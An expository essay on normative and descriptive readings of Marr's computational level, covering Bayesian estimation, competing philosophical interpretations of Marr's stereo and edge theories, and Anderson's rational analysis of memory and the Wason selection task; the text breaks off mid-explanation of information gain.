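# Normative and Descriptive Readings of Marr's Computational Level

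## Marr's three levels and the mathematics of an optimal answer

A computational-level theory explains what an information-processing system computes and why that is the right thing for it to compute. The term comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, whose book *Vision* appeared in 1982, and is now common in cognitive science. Its users disagree about whether such a theory describes what a system does or specifies what it should do.

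In *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) contrast Marr's own theories with Bayesian models of the mind, which many researchers also present as computational-level theories. In their view, Marr's theories describe, with some idealization, the mathematical function that the brain actually computes, which is the descriptive reading of the computational level. Bayesian models describe the function that the brain *should* compute, which is the normative reading, and the modelers then assume that the brain comes close to it. Researchers have since applied the same vocabulary to artificial systems. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions work on reinforcement-learning agents (programs that learn from reward) in which the computational level is the agent's task or objective, such as getting as much total reward as possible. The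 two readings differ here too, over whether the agent actually maximizes reward or only ought to.

### The cash register

Marr developed the idea of levels because he was disappointed with his own earlier work. In 1969 he had proposed that the cerebellum is a large, simple memory for motor skills. He later wrote that even if this was correct, it did not help anyone program a mechanical arm. Recordings from single neurons left him equally unsatisfied. Finding a cell that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother would prove that the cell exists, but would not explain why it exists or how to build one. He thought both lacked an analysis of the problem that the neurons were solving. Marr (1976) listed four levels of description in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, but he had settled on three by the time of *Vision*.

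Marr, in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening part of that book, explained them with a supermarket cash register.

- **Computational theory.** This level covers what the device does and why. The register adds. Addition is a mapping from pairs of numbers to single numbers, so that (3, 4) goes to 7, and this holds whether one writes the numbers in Arabic, Roman or binary notation.
- **Representation and algorithm.** This level covers how the device does it. Most registers use Arabic numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry when the sum goes over 9.
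- **Hardware implementation.** This level covers the physical parts, which may be gears or transistors. A child adding with pencil and paper may follow the same algorithm as the register with entirely different hardware.

The levels constrain one another only loosely. Many algorithms can perform addition, and each can run on many machines. Marr's favorite example was a tic-tac-toe computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built out of Tinkertoys, a children's construction set.

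The computational level covers what a system computes and, as a separate argument, why it computes that. Readers tend to remember only the "what". Marr argued that a cash register adds prices, rather than multiplying them, because addition fits the firm views shoppers already have about fair buying and selling. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and adding nothing to a purchase should not change its price (the rule for zero). The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier (commutativity), or on whether the shopper splits them into two piles and pays for each separately (associativity). Buying an item and returning it should cost nothing overall (inverses). Marr held that these rules together define addition.

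Strictly speaking, Marr's four rules don't single out addition. A register that cubes each price, adds the cubes and takes the cube root of the result also obeys all four, yet it would charge about 4.50 for two items priced at 3 and 4. Excluding it requires a further rule, which any shopper would accept, that *n* copies of an item cost *n* times the price of one. If prices come in whole cents, this rule and associativity together leave only addition, because every price is then the total for that many one-cent items. Marr's argument survives the repair, but even in an example this simple, it is easy to believe wrongly that a set of constraints has singled out one function.

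Bechtel and Shagrir give a biological case with the same structure. To hold the eyes in a new position, the brainstem of a cat, a monkey or a goldfish must turn signals about eye velocity into signals about eye position. The network that does this computes the integral of velocity over time, which is the "what". The "why" is physical, because the distance an eye has moved is the integral of its velocity. A network that computed a different function of the same inputs would send the eyes to the wrong place.

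In both cases the two halves fit together so well that readers can forget they are separate. If a fault made the register skip every tenth item, it would no longer add, but the argument for addition would be as good as before.

### Bayes' rule and expected loss

Unlike a cash register, an eye does not have all the information it needs, because many different scenes can produce the same image and the signals from the retina are noisy. Defining the right answer in such a case requires a theory of good guessing. The usual choice is Bayesian decision theory, which has one part for belief and another for action.

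The part for belief is Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis *h* and data *d*,

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d).

Here P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before anyone has seen the data. P(d | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. P(h | d) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the data. Dividing by P(d), the probability of the data across all the hypotheses, makes the posteriors add up to 1.

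In *Bayesianism*, Rescorla (2024) works through an example of a medical test. A disease affects 2.5% of the population, and the test is wrong 5% of the time for both sick and healthy people. John tests positive. Sick people who test positive make up 0.025 × 0.95 = 0.02375 of the population, and healthy people who test positive make up 0.975 × 0.05 = 0.04875. John's probability of being sick is therefore 0.02375 / (0.02375 + 0.04875), or about 33%. He is probably healthy even though the test is fairly accurate, because the disease is rare.

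Whether John should take the treatment depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, which Bayes' rule doesn't specify. A loss function assigns a number to each action in each state of the world, with higher numbers for worse outcomes. Economists and philosophers usually write about utility, which is loss with the sign reversed. Suppose needless treatment has a loss of 1, leaving the disease untreated has a loss of 10, and the correct choice has a loss of 0 in either case. An action's expected loss is its average loss across the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. This is 0.67 × 1 = 0.67 for treatment and 0.33 × 10 = 3.3 for doing nothing, so John should take the treatment even though he is probably healthy.

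Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, state the general rule for perception. Given an internal response *x*, the observer should choose the action *a* with the smallest value of

Σ l(s | x) × π(s) × L(s, a),

where the sum runs over the possible stimuli *s*, *l* is the likelihood, π is the prior and *L* is the loss. An optimal action, in this sense, is one with the lowest expected loss.

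### Estimating a speed

Suppose a visual system has to estimate an object's velocity along a line, with positive numbers for motion to the right and negative numbers for motion to the left. Most objects are still or slow, so let the prior be a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 4. Vision researchers assume priors of this shape, as Körding, Ku and Wolpert noted in 2004, and a well-known model of speed perception depends on one. The eye's measurement is 6, and its measurement errors are also normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 4.

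The prior probability of a speed *s* is proportional to exp(−s²/8). The likelihood of measuring 6 when the speed is *s* is proportional to exp(−(6 − s)²/8). Bayes' rule multiplies the two, which means adding the exponents:

−[s² + (6 − s)²] / 8 = −(s − 3)²/4 − 9/4.

The 9/4 does not depend on *s*, so it drops out when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. This leaves a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 2.

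The system still has to turn this posterior into a single estimate. If the loss is the square of the error, the expected loss of reporting *d* is (d − 3)² + 2, which is smallest at d = 3, where it equals 2. Reporting the raw measurement of 6 would have an expected loss of 11. Lancaster University's *Week 5 Bayesian statistics* states that, in general, the best report is the mean of the posterior under squared error, its median under absolute error, and its mode (the peak) if every miss counts as equally bad. On a bell curve these are all the same, so the answer here is 3 under any of the three losses.

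There is a shortcut for problems of this kind. When the prior has mean 0,

best estimate = measurement × prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance).

With noise variance 4, a measurement of 6 gives an estimate of 6 × 4/8 = 3. If fog raises the noise variance to 12, the same measurement gives 6 × 4/16 = 1.5. The noisier measurement gets less weight relative to the prior, so the estimate moves closer to zero.

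Optimal estimates can be badly wrong. Whenever an object is moving at 6, a system that follows the formula in clear air will report 3 on average. The formula is best only on average across all speeds, weighted by their prior probabilities.

### "Optimal" needs a problem

The measurement in the example was always 6, but the best answer was 3 in one case and 1.5 in another. Changing other parts of the problem produces other best answers.

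| Prior variance | Noise variance | Loss and options | Best report for a measurement of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | squared error | 3 |
| 4 | 12 | squared error | 1.5 |
| 12 | 4 | squared error | 4.5 |
| 4 | 4 | absolute error, with underestimates costing three times as much as overestimates | about 3.95 |
| 4 | 4 | squared error, but the system can report only 0 or 5 | 5 |

Every number in the last column is optimal, but "optimal" has no meaning until someone specifies the prior, the likelihood, the loss function and the set of options. "Human vision is optimal" is therefore incomplete in the same way as "Paris is closer". Rahnev and Denison call general statements about the optimality of perceptual decisions meaningless. For the same reason, Anderson (2025), in *Rational Analysis*, describes a method of specifying the goals, the environment and the limits on computation before deriving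 an optimum.

Experimenters often fill in the problem by convention. According to Rahnev and Denison, they usually assume that the noise is Gaussian and that participants have adopted the experimenter's prior and loss function. These assumptions are reasonable places to start, but they can fail without anyone noticing. In a detection task, for example, volunteers report whether a faint signal was present. Some may feel that reporting a signal that wasn't there is a kind of lie, and so treat it as worse than missing a real one. Their answers would be biased under the experimenter's loss function but might be optimal under their own. In *Behavior is sensible but not globally optimal*, a later reply to their critics, Rahnev and Denison (2019) attribute much of the dispute about optimal perception to inconsistent use of the word "optimal".

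### Three different claims

Once the problem is fixed, there are three things one might want to claim about a system and a function *f*:

1. The system computes *f*.
2. *f* is the ideal solution to the problem the system faces.
3. The system computes *f* because *f* is the ideal solution.

Fleig-Goldstein (2026) sets them out this way in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, crediting the philosopher David Danks. Establishing all of them provides a teleological explanation, which explains a trait by the purpose it serves.

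These claims call for different kinds of evidence. Take a device that halves whatever speed it measures. Feeding it measurements and recording its outputs can show that it halves them. Showing that halving is ideal requires the statistics of the environment, a loss function and the algebra above, but doesn't require looking at the device. Showing that the device halves *because* halving is ideal requires knowing something about how it came to be that way, specifically whether evolution, learning or an engineer would have produced a different device if a different function had been better.

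Some of these claims can be true while others are false. In fog, where dividing by four is ideal, the halving device still halves its input. Or if an engineer made the device halve its input only so that the numbers would fit on a small dial, and someone later happened to install it where the prior variance and the noise variance are both 4, halving would be ideal, but that would not be why the device halves its input. Nobody worries about this with the cash register, because its makers knew what shoppers wanted and built it accordingly, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about the visual system.

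A natural test is to change the problem. If a system goes from 3 to 1.5 in fog, that counts against the dial explanation. But it does not settle the matter, because a system that adjusts to fog is computing a function that takes the noise level as a second input, and one can still ask why it computes that function.

The mathematics is the same whichever claim a researcher has in mind, so it is easy to move from one claim to another without noticing. Rescorla distinguishes three uses of Bayesian theory: to evaluate how an ideal agent would reason, to guide one's own reasoning, and to describe how some system actually works. Tauber, Navarro and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian models of cognition revisited*, make a similar division within psychology. They write that the more common kind of Bayesian model is a standard for judging whether people are optimal. The other kind describes what people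 do without suggesting that it is rational, and in their case studies the two approaches lead to different models of cognition. A researcher using the second kind could fit a prior to someone's speed estimates and never ask whether real objects move at those speeds. Love (2015) likewise warns that not every Bayesian account is a rational one, but notes that people in the field now routinely take "computational level" to mean optimal in some sense. Whether Marr took it that way is disputed.

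## What a computational-level theory claims: five readings of Marr

Marr never said exactly what a computational-level theory has to contain. He offered the example of a cash register, a few general remarks and a set of worked theories about particular visual tasks, and philosophers still disagree about what those theories have in common. In *Marr’s Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, Shagrir and Bechtel reject three interpretations and defend a fourth. Bayesian modelers hold a fifth. Passages in Marr can be quoted to support all five, so quoting him won't settle which is right. A better test is the theory of stereo vision he developed with Tomaso Poggio, because in his book he marks exactly where the computational part of that theory ends.

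### Matching the two eyes' views

The two eyes view an object from slightly different positions, so its image falls in a slightly different place in each eye. The brain uses this difference, called disparity, to estimate distance. To measure disparity, it first has to work out which element of the left image matches which element of the right.

Marr's illustration has four identical dots in each eye's view, L1 to L4 on the left and R1 to R4 on the right. Any left dot could match any right dot, giving 16 possible pairs. Only four are correct (L1 with R1, L2 with R2 and so on), and the other 12 are "false targets". Nothing in the images shows which are which. Marr (1982), in *Vision*, points out that pairing the dots in reverse order (L1 with R4, L2 with R3 and so on) looks just as valid. That solution would put the dots in a line receding from the viewer, but people never see them that way.

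Marr and Poggio (1976), in *Cooperative Computation of Stereo Disparity*, got rid of the false targets by using two facts about the physical world. A point on a surface has only one position at a time. And matter comes in cohesive objects, whose surfaces are generally smooth compared with their distance from the viewer. Each fact gives a rule for matching:

- **Uniqueness.** Each element gets at most one disparity, so it can have at most one partner.
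- **Continuity.** Disparity varies smoothly almost everywhere, because the boundaries where depth jumps take up only a small part of an image.

Uniqueness alone allows 24 ways to match all four dots. If the dots sit at positions 1 to 4 in each image, the correct matching gives every pair a disparity of 0. The reversed matching gives disparities of −3, −1, 1 and 3, which jump by 2 from one dot to the next, so continuity counts against it. Disparity also varies between pairs in each of the other 22 matchings.

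The rules hold for marks on surfaces, not for raw brightness. A point in the image of a goldfish bowl can receive light from both the fish and the glass, in which case it has no single position in space. In *Vision*, Marr therefore added a compatibility rule: two elements can match only if the same physical mark could have produced both.

He then argued that the rules are sufficient, meaning that any matching that obeys them is correct. Suppose randomly placed black dots fill a fraction *v* of the positions in each image. At the true disparity every dot has a match, so matches fill a fraction *v* of the positions. At a wrong disparity a match requires two unrelated dots to coincide, which happens at only *v*² of the positions. With *v* = 0.02, roughly the lowest density for which Marr thought the argument worked, matches fill 2% of the positions at the true disparity and 0.04% at a wrong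 one. The true matches therefore stand out clearly, provided the surface stays near one disparity over a large enough patch.

Marr wrote that finding an assumption of this kind and establishing its validity is precisely what he meant by a computational theory. The first algorithm he and Poggio then developed was a network in which candidate matches support neighbors at the same disparity and suppress rivals that would violate uniqueness. Experiments on human vision convinced them that the brain uses a different algorithm, so they replaced theirs but kept the computational theory.

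Shagrir and Bechtel imagine a world where objects have such spiky surfaces that disparity changes almost everywhere. There might be no matching that satisfies continuity. Even if there were one, we would have no reason to expect it to pair up marks from the same object. A visual system like ours could compute exactly what it computes now and fail to find the right matches.

### Five accounts of the same theory

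According to Shagrir and Bechtel, most interpreters think the computational level specifies a task by what its inputs and outputs represent. In stereo vision, for example, the system goes from elements of two images to pairs of elements that come from the same object. On this standard reading, explanation proper begins with the algorithm. Its supporters can cite Marr's description of the top level as a "mapping from one kind of information to another".

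A theory of this kind only states the problem. It leaves out uniqueness and continuity, which were most of what Marr and Poggio contributed. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who identifies Marr's top level with a description of this sort, called the label "computational" misleading, and it would be if the level contained nothing else. Stating the task can still be hard. Willems (2011), in *Re-appreciating the why of cognition*, notes that "to read" is an incomplete description of a goal, since proofreading a manuscript is different from enjoying a poem.

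The philosopher Frances Egan takes a computational-level theory to specify a function in the mathematician's sense. For stereo vision, this is a pairing function that obeys uniqueness and continuity. She treats what the inputs and outputs represent as a "gloss", a commentary that connects the mathematics to the ability researchers wanted to explain. Marr sometimes writes this way too, as when he gives a formula for the signal the retina sends and calls it a precise specification of what the retina does. Egan (2017), in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, argues that such a description makes sense of inputs and outputs that might otherwise look like a jumble, and predicts outputs well beyond the observed data.

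Shagrir and Bechtel object that Egan drops Marr's "why". This is only half fair to Egan's 2017 paper, where Egan says that the retina's computation would help an animal see in some environments but not in others, and that Marr's top level also includes the general facts about the environment that the explanation needs. The remaining disagreement is over whether the mathematics is the core of the theory and the environment a supplement, or whether the mathematics is only half of the theory.

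A more serious objection concerns the mathematics itself. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, describes an electrical gate whose output voltage is low only when both inputs are low. If high voltage stands for "true", the gate computes OR. If low voltage stands for "true", it computes AND. When the gate is connected to pressure sensors on the left and right of a mechanical arm's grasping surface, OR explains the arm's movements if high voltage signals pressure, while AND explains them if low voltage does. The gate is the same in both cases, so even a bare description of what a system computes depends on something outside the system. Shagrir thinks it depends on what the voltages represent, while others appeal to causal connections or to the environment.

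Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver are among the philosophers who hold that explaining an ability means revealing the parts and causal organization behind it. They read a computational theory as a sketch of a mechanism, with the parts still to be filled in. This fits Marr's view that understanding a device completely requires all three levels. It fits the stereo theory less well. The pairing function narrows the search for a mechanism, but the smoothness of surfaces is not a part of the brain, so more neural detail would not add it to the sketch. Marr also wanted an analysis of the task that did not depend on the mechanisms in our heads.

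On Shagrir and Bechtel's own reading, a computational-level theory specifies a function and the facts about the environment that make it suitable for the task. They rely on a 1977 paper in which Marr said that this level covers a computation's "basis in the physical world". The stereo theory, which moves from facts about surfaces to rules for matching, fits their reading very well. Shagrir (2010), in *Marr on computational-level theories*, adds that the explanation works by showing a similarity between relations among cells and relations among the things they represent. This addition is less secure, because Bechtel and Shagrir concede that Marr never discusses such structural similarities explicitly.

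For Bayesian modelers, a computational-level theory describes the ideal solution to a problem. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) say that the computational level concerns what abstract problem a system solves and "what the ideal solution looks like". The algorithmic level concerns how the system might approximate that solution. In a Bayesian version of the stereo theory, continuity would become a prior that favors smooth surfaces, and the ideal matching would be the one with the lowest expected loss given both images.

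Two passages in Marr support this reading, though both are weaker than they look. He wrote that separating the levels lets researchers show that a computation "is optimal in some sense or is guaranteed to function correctly". The second half of that phrase, which some people omit when they quote it, describes the stereo theory, which contains no loss function. He also called Noam Chomsky's grammar a true computational theory because it specifies what the analysis of an English sentence "should be". But that "should" refers to the rules of English, and an analysis can be correct under those rules without being the best solution to anything.

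The spiky world separates the five accounts.

| Reading | What the theory of stereo vision states | What changes in the spiky world |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The system pairs elements that come from the same object | The statement becomes false |
| Egan | The system computes a pairing function that obeys uniqueness and continuity | The function is the same, but computing it no longer explains seeing depth |
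| Piccinini and Craver | An outline of a mechanism that computes this function | Nothing in the outline |
| Shagrir and Bechtel | The system computes this function, and smooth, cohesive surfaces make it suitable | The first half stays true and the second becomes false |
| Bayesian | This function is close to the ideal solution, and the system approximates it | The ideal solution changes, and the system no longer approximates it |

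### Finding edges

Marr's theory of edge detection is a simpler example that raises the same issues. Suppose the brightness along a row of an image is 10, 10, 10, 12, 18, 20, 20, 20. The differences between neighbors are 0, 0, 2, 6, 2, 0, 0, with a peak where brightness changes fastest. The differences between those differences are 0, 2, 4, −4, −2, 0. They switch from positive to negative at the same place, and Marr called such a switch a zero-crossing. In his theory, edges are found by blurring the image with a bell-shaped filter (a Gaussian), applying a two-dimensional version of the second difference (the Laplacian) and marking the zero-crossings.

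Egan's reading covers all of this. But Marr added that "we have no right to call these edges" without a further argument, because an edge is partly a physical thing, such as the boundary of an object. He argued that brightness changes in an image come from changes in lighting, surface reflectance, depth or orientation, and that these are usually confined to particular places. So if filters of several sizes find a zero-crossing in the same position, it probably marks one physical change. Because this argument relies on a fact about scenes, it supports Shagrir and Bechtel's reading.

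The optimality reading also gets some of its best evidence here. Marr complained that earlier researchers could not try to prove which edge operator was optimal, because nobody had formulated what the operators should be doing. He chose the Gaussian because it is, in a strict sense, the best function for localizing both position and spatial frequency (the fineness of a pattern). He chose the Laplacian because it treats all orientations alike, which saves computation. These are claims that some filters are better than others. They don't show that the whole procedure finds physical boundaries as reliably as possible, and Marr didn't try to show that.

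### Fit without optimality

According to Shagrir and Bechtel, the "why" in a computational theory has to show that the computation has a basis in the world where the system operates, but not that it is optimal. A rule of thumb meets this requirement if it works because it captures a real relation between cues and outcomes.

Marr's discussion of the housefly supports them. One of the fly's visual systems steers it toward small moving objects, with settings that suit another fly a few inches away. The system would fail to intercept an elephant 100 yards away, and the fly sometimes wastes energy chasing a falling leaf. Marr said explicitly that the fly's information is not optimal, yet he held that researchers could understand the system in the same way as human vision. A Bayesian might reply that the system is optimal if we take into account the computation it requires. Marr did mention that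 better information would take much more computing, but he argued only that the fly can tolerate its mistakes.

The earlier example of estimating speed shows how far fit and optimality can diverge. With a prior variance and a noise variance of 4, a device that multiplies every measurement by *k* has an average squared error of

4(1 − k)² + 4k².

The average squared error is 4 for a device that reports its raw measurements (*k* = 1) and 2 for the optimal device (*k* = 0.5). A device with *k* = 0.6 has an error of 2.08. It also exploits the fact that most objects are slow or still, and it does almost as well as the optimal device. Fit explains why a system shrinks its measurements, but not why it uses 0.5 rather than 0.6. A researcher who found 0.6 would need to explain the discrepancy under the optimality reading, but would have no discrepancy to explain under Shagrir and Bechtel's.

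Fit still rules out some functions. Marr criticized several rival stereo algorithms for allowing only one surface in any direction from the viewer. That rule is false, since someone looking into a shallow lake sees both the surface and the bottom. His own uniqueness rule is only that each visible mark belongs to one place. Even this has exceptions, as when two marks line up for one eye but not the other. *The Uniqueness Constraint Revisited* treats such rules as a trade-off between effectiveness and flexibility, and suggests that the right balance may vary between species. It asks only for an "acceptable" balance, not the best one.

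Marr wanted the stereo theory to guarantee the right answer, in addition to providing fit. Such an answer is also optimal under any loss function that penalizes mistakes, because no other answer can do better. This helps explain why both camps find support in his work. When the images and the constraints together determine the answer, the function that works and the ideal solution are the same function. They differ when the evidence leaves several answers open, as a noisy measurement of speed does, and only then does choosing between the answers require a prior and a loss function.

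Fit with the environment is therefore a third position, though it is closer to the descriptive reading. It concerns the function the system actually computes and the system's actual environment. It adds a standard of success that a list of inputs and outputs lacks, namely that matched elements should come from the same object. But it doesn't require the function to be the best possible one.

Identifying the constraints also takes evidence. Shagrir and Bechtel criticize Marr for working out his constraints with almost no empirical research, and Poggio for saying that general knowledge of the physical world was enough. They cite a 1981 study by Lee and Reddish of gannets diving into the sea. A gannet can tell how soon it will hit the surface from the rate at which the image of the water expands, which is not an obvious fact about solid objects.

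However, Shagrir and Bechtel claim too much when they say that such facts partly explain why the visual system computes one function rather than another. Suitability alone can't show that they do, just as optimality alone couldn't in the case of the halving device, which an engineer built to suit a small dial.

### When the system makes an error

A system can go wrong because it malfunctions, like the cash register that skips every tenth item, or because the assumptions built into it are false. On Egan's definition, a device adds if its physical states map onto numbers so that whenever it enters the states for *n* and *m*, it then enters the state for *n* + *m*. Read strictly, this implies that the faulty register computes some other function perfectly rather than adding badly. To call the skipped item a fault, we have to idealize, which means deciding which behavior to ignore. Piccinini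 and Craver can trace the fault to a broken part, but they too need to know what the register does when it works properly. Shagrir and Bechtel's reading has the same problem, since it starts from the function that the system computes. The standard and Bayesian readings avoid it because each specifies a right answer independently of the device's behavior.

A straight stick that looks bent in water is a different case, because nothing in the eye or brain has broken. Marr explained the illusion by saying that evolution equipped human vision to allow for many changes, such as uneven lighting, but not for the bending of light by water. He added that a heron might correct for this bending, since it catches fish that it first sees from above the surface.

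On the standard reading, the visual system has misrepresented the stick. Egan disagrees, holding in the *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of a 2025 book, that mental states have accuracy conditions only relative to a gloss. The mathematical theory therefore contains no error here, and the mistake appears only when someone interprets the output as a claim about a stick. Piccinini and Craver's sketch likewise describes a mechanism in working order. Shagrir and Bechtel's reading explains more because it identifies the assumption that failed, that light travels straight from the object to the eye, and predicts the same error wherever that assumption is false.

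A Bayesian may deny that the visual system did anything wrong. Bent images usually come from bent objects, so "bent" could be the best guess, just as 3 was the best report for a measurement of 6. For a heron, the best guess from the same image could be "straight". Whether the human answer counts as a failure then depends on the modeler's assumption about how often people look at sticks in water.

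## Rational analysis: deriving behaviour from goals and environment

In 1990 the cognitive psychologist John Anderson introduced rational analysis, a method built around measurable facts about the world, such as how often people look at sticks in water. Many Bayesian modelers use it to construct computational-level theories on the normative reading. Reijula notes in *How could a rational analysis model explain?* that Marr gave no systematic account of how to construct such theories.

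### Six steps

Chater and Oaksford (2000), in *The Rational Analysis of Mind and Behavior*, set out Anderson's method as a cycle:

1. State exactly what goals the system serves.
2. Describe mathematically the environment that it has adapted to.
3. Assume as little as possible about the limits on its computation.
4. Derive the behavior that would be optimal given steps 1 to 3.
5. Compare this prediction with the experimental evidence.
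6. Repeat, refining the theory.

The theorist takes the loss function from the goals and the prior and likelihood from the environment, then uses the limits on computation to narrow the set of options. On the first pass, the theorist does all of this before consulting any data on behavior.

According to Reijula, Anderson turned to this method because he doubted that the experiments of the time could reveal the mechanisms of thought. Psychologists had no clear account of what those mechanisms did, and rival models of them often fit the same data. Because the environment is easier to observe, Anderson (1991) derived his predictions in *Is human cognition adaptive?* from the statistics of the environment instead of from assumptions about the mind's structure. He applied the method to memory, categorization, causal inference and problem solving, each time weighing an expected gain against the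 mental effort required.

Theorists use the optimal solution to explain behaviour, but the people they study need not calculate it. Chater and Oaksford borrow Marr's analogy that aerodynamics helps explain why birds can fly, even though birds know nothing about aerodynamics.

### Normative and adaptive rationality

Psychologists had usually judged people's reasoning by the rules of logic or probability. Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, follow Anderson in distinguishing normative from adaptive rationality. Normative rationality means meeting general standards of correct reasoning, while adaptive rationality means behaving in the way that works best in a specific environment, whether or not reasoning produced the behavior.

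Adaptive rationality and correct reasoning can each occur without the other. The device that halves every speed it measures is adaptively rational in clear air, although it doesn't reason. A driver who applied Bayes' rule flawlessly, but with a prior learned on highways, would reason correctly and still misjudge speeds in a parking lot.

Rationality must involve more than success in an environment, however. Chater and Oaksford point out that digestion also serves an animal well, yet nobody calls a stomach rational. They argue that everyday thinking succeeds *because* it comes close to what probability theory or decision theory prescribes for the environment. The psychologists Jonathan Evans and David Over disagree, because they think people can reliably achieve their goals without having reasons that a formal theory would justify. Chater and Oaksford object that this leaves the success unexplained.

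### Memory and the odds of need

No system with a huge store of items can keep them all within immediate reach, so forgetting is not necessarily a defect. In *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991), Anderson and Schooler argue that the best policy is to make the items a person is most likely to need the easiest to retrieve.

Suppose the system considers memories in descending order of *p*, the probability that the person needs each one now. Considering a memory takes effort *C*, and retrieving the right one brings a gain of *G*. The search should stop once *C* > *pG*, because the effort of considering each remaining memory would exceed the expected gain. If *C* is 1 and *G* is 50, the search stops before considering memories with *p* below 0.02. Anderson and Schooler did not measure *C* or *G*, so the rule explains why there should be a cutoff but doesn't predict where it falls.

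Predicting which memories will fall below the cutoff requires knowing how *p* depends on past use. In 1989, Anderson and Milson adapted a mathematical model of library loans, in which demand varies between items and over time. Anderson and Schooler later conceded that libraries don't face the same demands as human memory. Critics, including Herbert Simon, had also argued that the predictions really came from auxiliary assumptions in the model's mathematics. Anderson and Schooler therefore used counts to estimate how *p* depends on past use.

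They used two years of headlines from the *New York Times*, a collection of speech to children, and nearly five years of Anderson's e-mail. Someone reading a headline containing "Qaddafi" has to remember who Qaddafi is, and someone receiving a message has to remember something about the sender. For each source, they took a window of 100 days (100 utterances for speech) and calculated how often items with a given history in that window appeared on the next day (or in the next utterance).

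Items that had appeared more often were more likely to appear again. A word that had appeared in headlines on 30 of the past 100 days had about a 30% chance of appearing on day 101. In speech to children, the chance was 0.76 times the past proportion, and in e-mail, 0.9 times.

Anderson and Schooler also found that the odds of an item reappearing, *p*/(1 − *p*), fell as a power of the time since it last appeared. The exponents were 0.73 for headlines, 0.77 for speech and 0.83 for e-mail. For headlines, each doubling of that time cut the odds by about 40%.

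Human forgetting has a similar shape. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus learned lists of nonsense syllables and relearned them after delays of 20 minutes to 31 days. The percentage of work he saved the second time is close to

47.56 × *T*^(−0.126),

where *T* is the delay in hours. This gives 48% after an hour, 32% after a day and 21% after 31 days. Many psychologists had assumed that forgetting was exponential, with memory losing a constant fraction of what was left in every hour. An exponential curve through the first two of these values would leave practically nothing after 31 days.

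The exponents don't match. Ebbinghaus's savings fell by only about 8% with each doubling of the delay, while the odds in the headlines fell by 40%. Anderson and Schooler didn't expect them to match, because a further step lies between the need for a memory and performance in an experiment. Suppose the number of memories with odds near *q* is proportional to *q*^(−*k*), so most memories have very low odds. The number with odds above *q* is then proportional to *q*^(−(*k* − 1)), and so is the time to search from the highest odds down to an item with odds *q*. If need odds fall with delay *T* as *T*^(−*c*), retrieval time rises as *T*^(*c*(*k* − 1)). A similar argument applies to the odds of recalling an item at all. Nobody had measured *k* for human memories, so the headlines predict the shape of the forgetting curve but not how steep it is.

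Even so, the prediction could have failed. If the need odds in headlines had fallen exponentially, raising them to a power would have produced another exponential curve, and no choice of *k* would have matched the curve found in experiments.

Memory also depends on how study sessions are spaced. In a 1976 experiment by Glenberg, people who studied an item twice did better on an early test if the two sessions had been close together, but better on a late test if they had been far apart. Anderson and Schooler selected words that had appeared exactly twice in 100 days and found the same reversal in the chance of a word appearing again, in all three sources. A name that appears twice in one week and then drops out of the news probably belonged to a story that has ended, while one that appears twice, two months apart, is more likely to be of lasting interest.

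Anderson and Schooler also offered a formula for the strength of a memory, choosing some of its numbers to fit experimental results. The formula adds up the contributions of past exposures, each of which fades as a power of time. They set one constant to 0.61 because that value worked in all their applications. They set the initial rate of decay to 0.125 for Glenberg's experiment and to 1.5 for an experiment on short-term retention. The formula reproduces both sets of results well, but this is much weaker evidence than their counts, which they made without fitting anything to memory experiments.

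The counts also have limits, because human memory did not evolve to deal with the *New York Times*. The argument therefore depends on the same patterns holding across many kinds of demand, and the agreement between three such different sources is some reason to think that they do. Anderson and Schooler believed that memory is structured as it is because of how the environment is structured, but they accepted that the resemblance could be an accident. Showing that a function is ideal therefore does not establish that a system computes it for that reason.

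Later work tried to predict the size of the effects as well as their shape. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS), the early databases were too small for this, and much larger collections of Twitter messages and Reddit comments have since led to a revised model and precise predictions. A conference abstract, *A More Rational Theory of Memory?*, describes an algorithm that uses such data to predict how fast people will recognize items. It relies on a "reciprocal square-root law", in which the best retrieval time is proportional to 1/√*p*. One can derive such a law by assuming that memories share a fixed total retrieval speed (the sum of 1/*t* over all of them) and minimizing the average time, Σ*pt*. An item needed four times as often should then take half as long to retrieve. Such a law fixes the exponent that Anderson and Schooler had to leave open. Omnicuris' *environmental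 patterns predict memory performance*, a summary of a 2026 experiment by Anderson and colleagues, reports a high correlation between these environmental probabilities and how fluently people recognized words.

### The four cards

The psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, K, 2 and 7. Participants say which cards they would turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other."

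Only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, so the logical answer is E and 7. In results Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird published in 1970, 4% of participants gave that answer, 46% chose E and 2, and 33% chose E alone. Oaksford and Chater pooled 34 versions of the task, with 845 participants. On average, 89% chose E, 62% chose 2, 25% chose 7 and 16% chose K.

Many psychologists took this as evidence that people reason badly. Oaksford and Chater argued that participants treat the puzzle as a problem of gathering evidence, like finding out whether eating tripe makes people sick. Asking someone who has eaten tripe is clearly useful. Asking someone who feels sick is also worthwhile, because there are few such people and tripe might be the cause. Asking someone who feels fine is usually a waste of time, since most people who feel fine haven't eaten any tripe.

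To make this precise, they assumed that participants are choosing between two hypotheses. Under one, the rule holds. Under the other, letters and numbers are unrelated. Uncertainty about the hypotheses is

−Σ P(*h*) log₂ P(*h*),

which is 1 bit when the two are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The expected information gain of a card is the present uncertainty minus the average uncertainty that will remain after turning it over.

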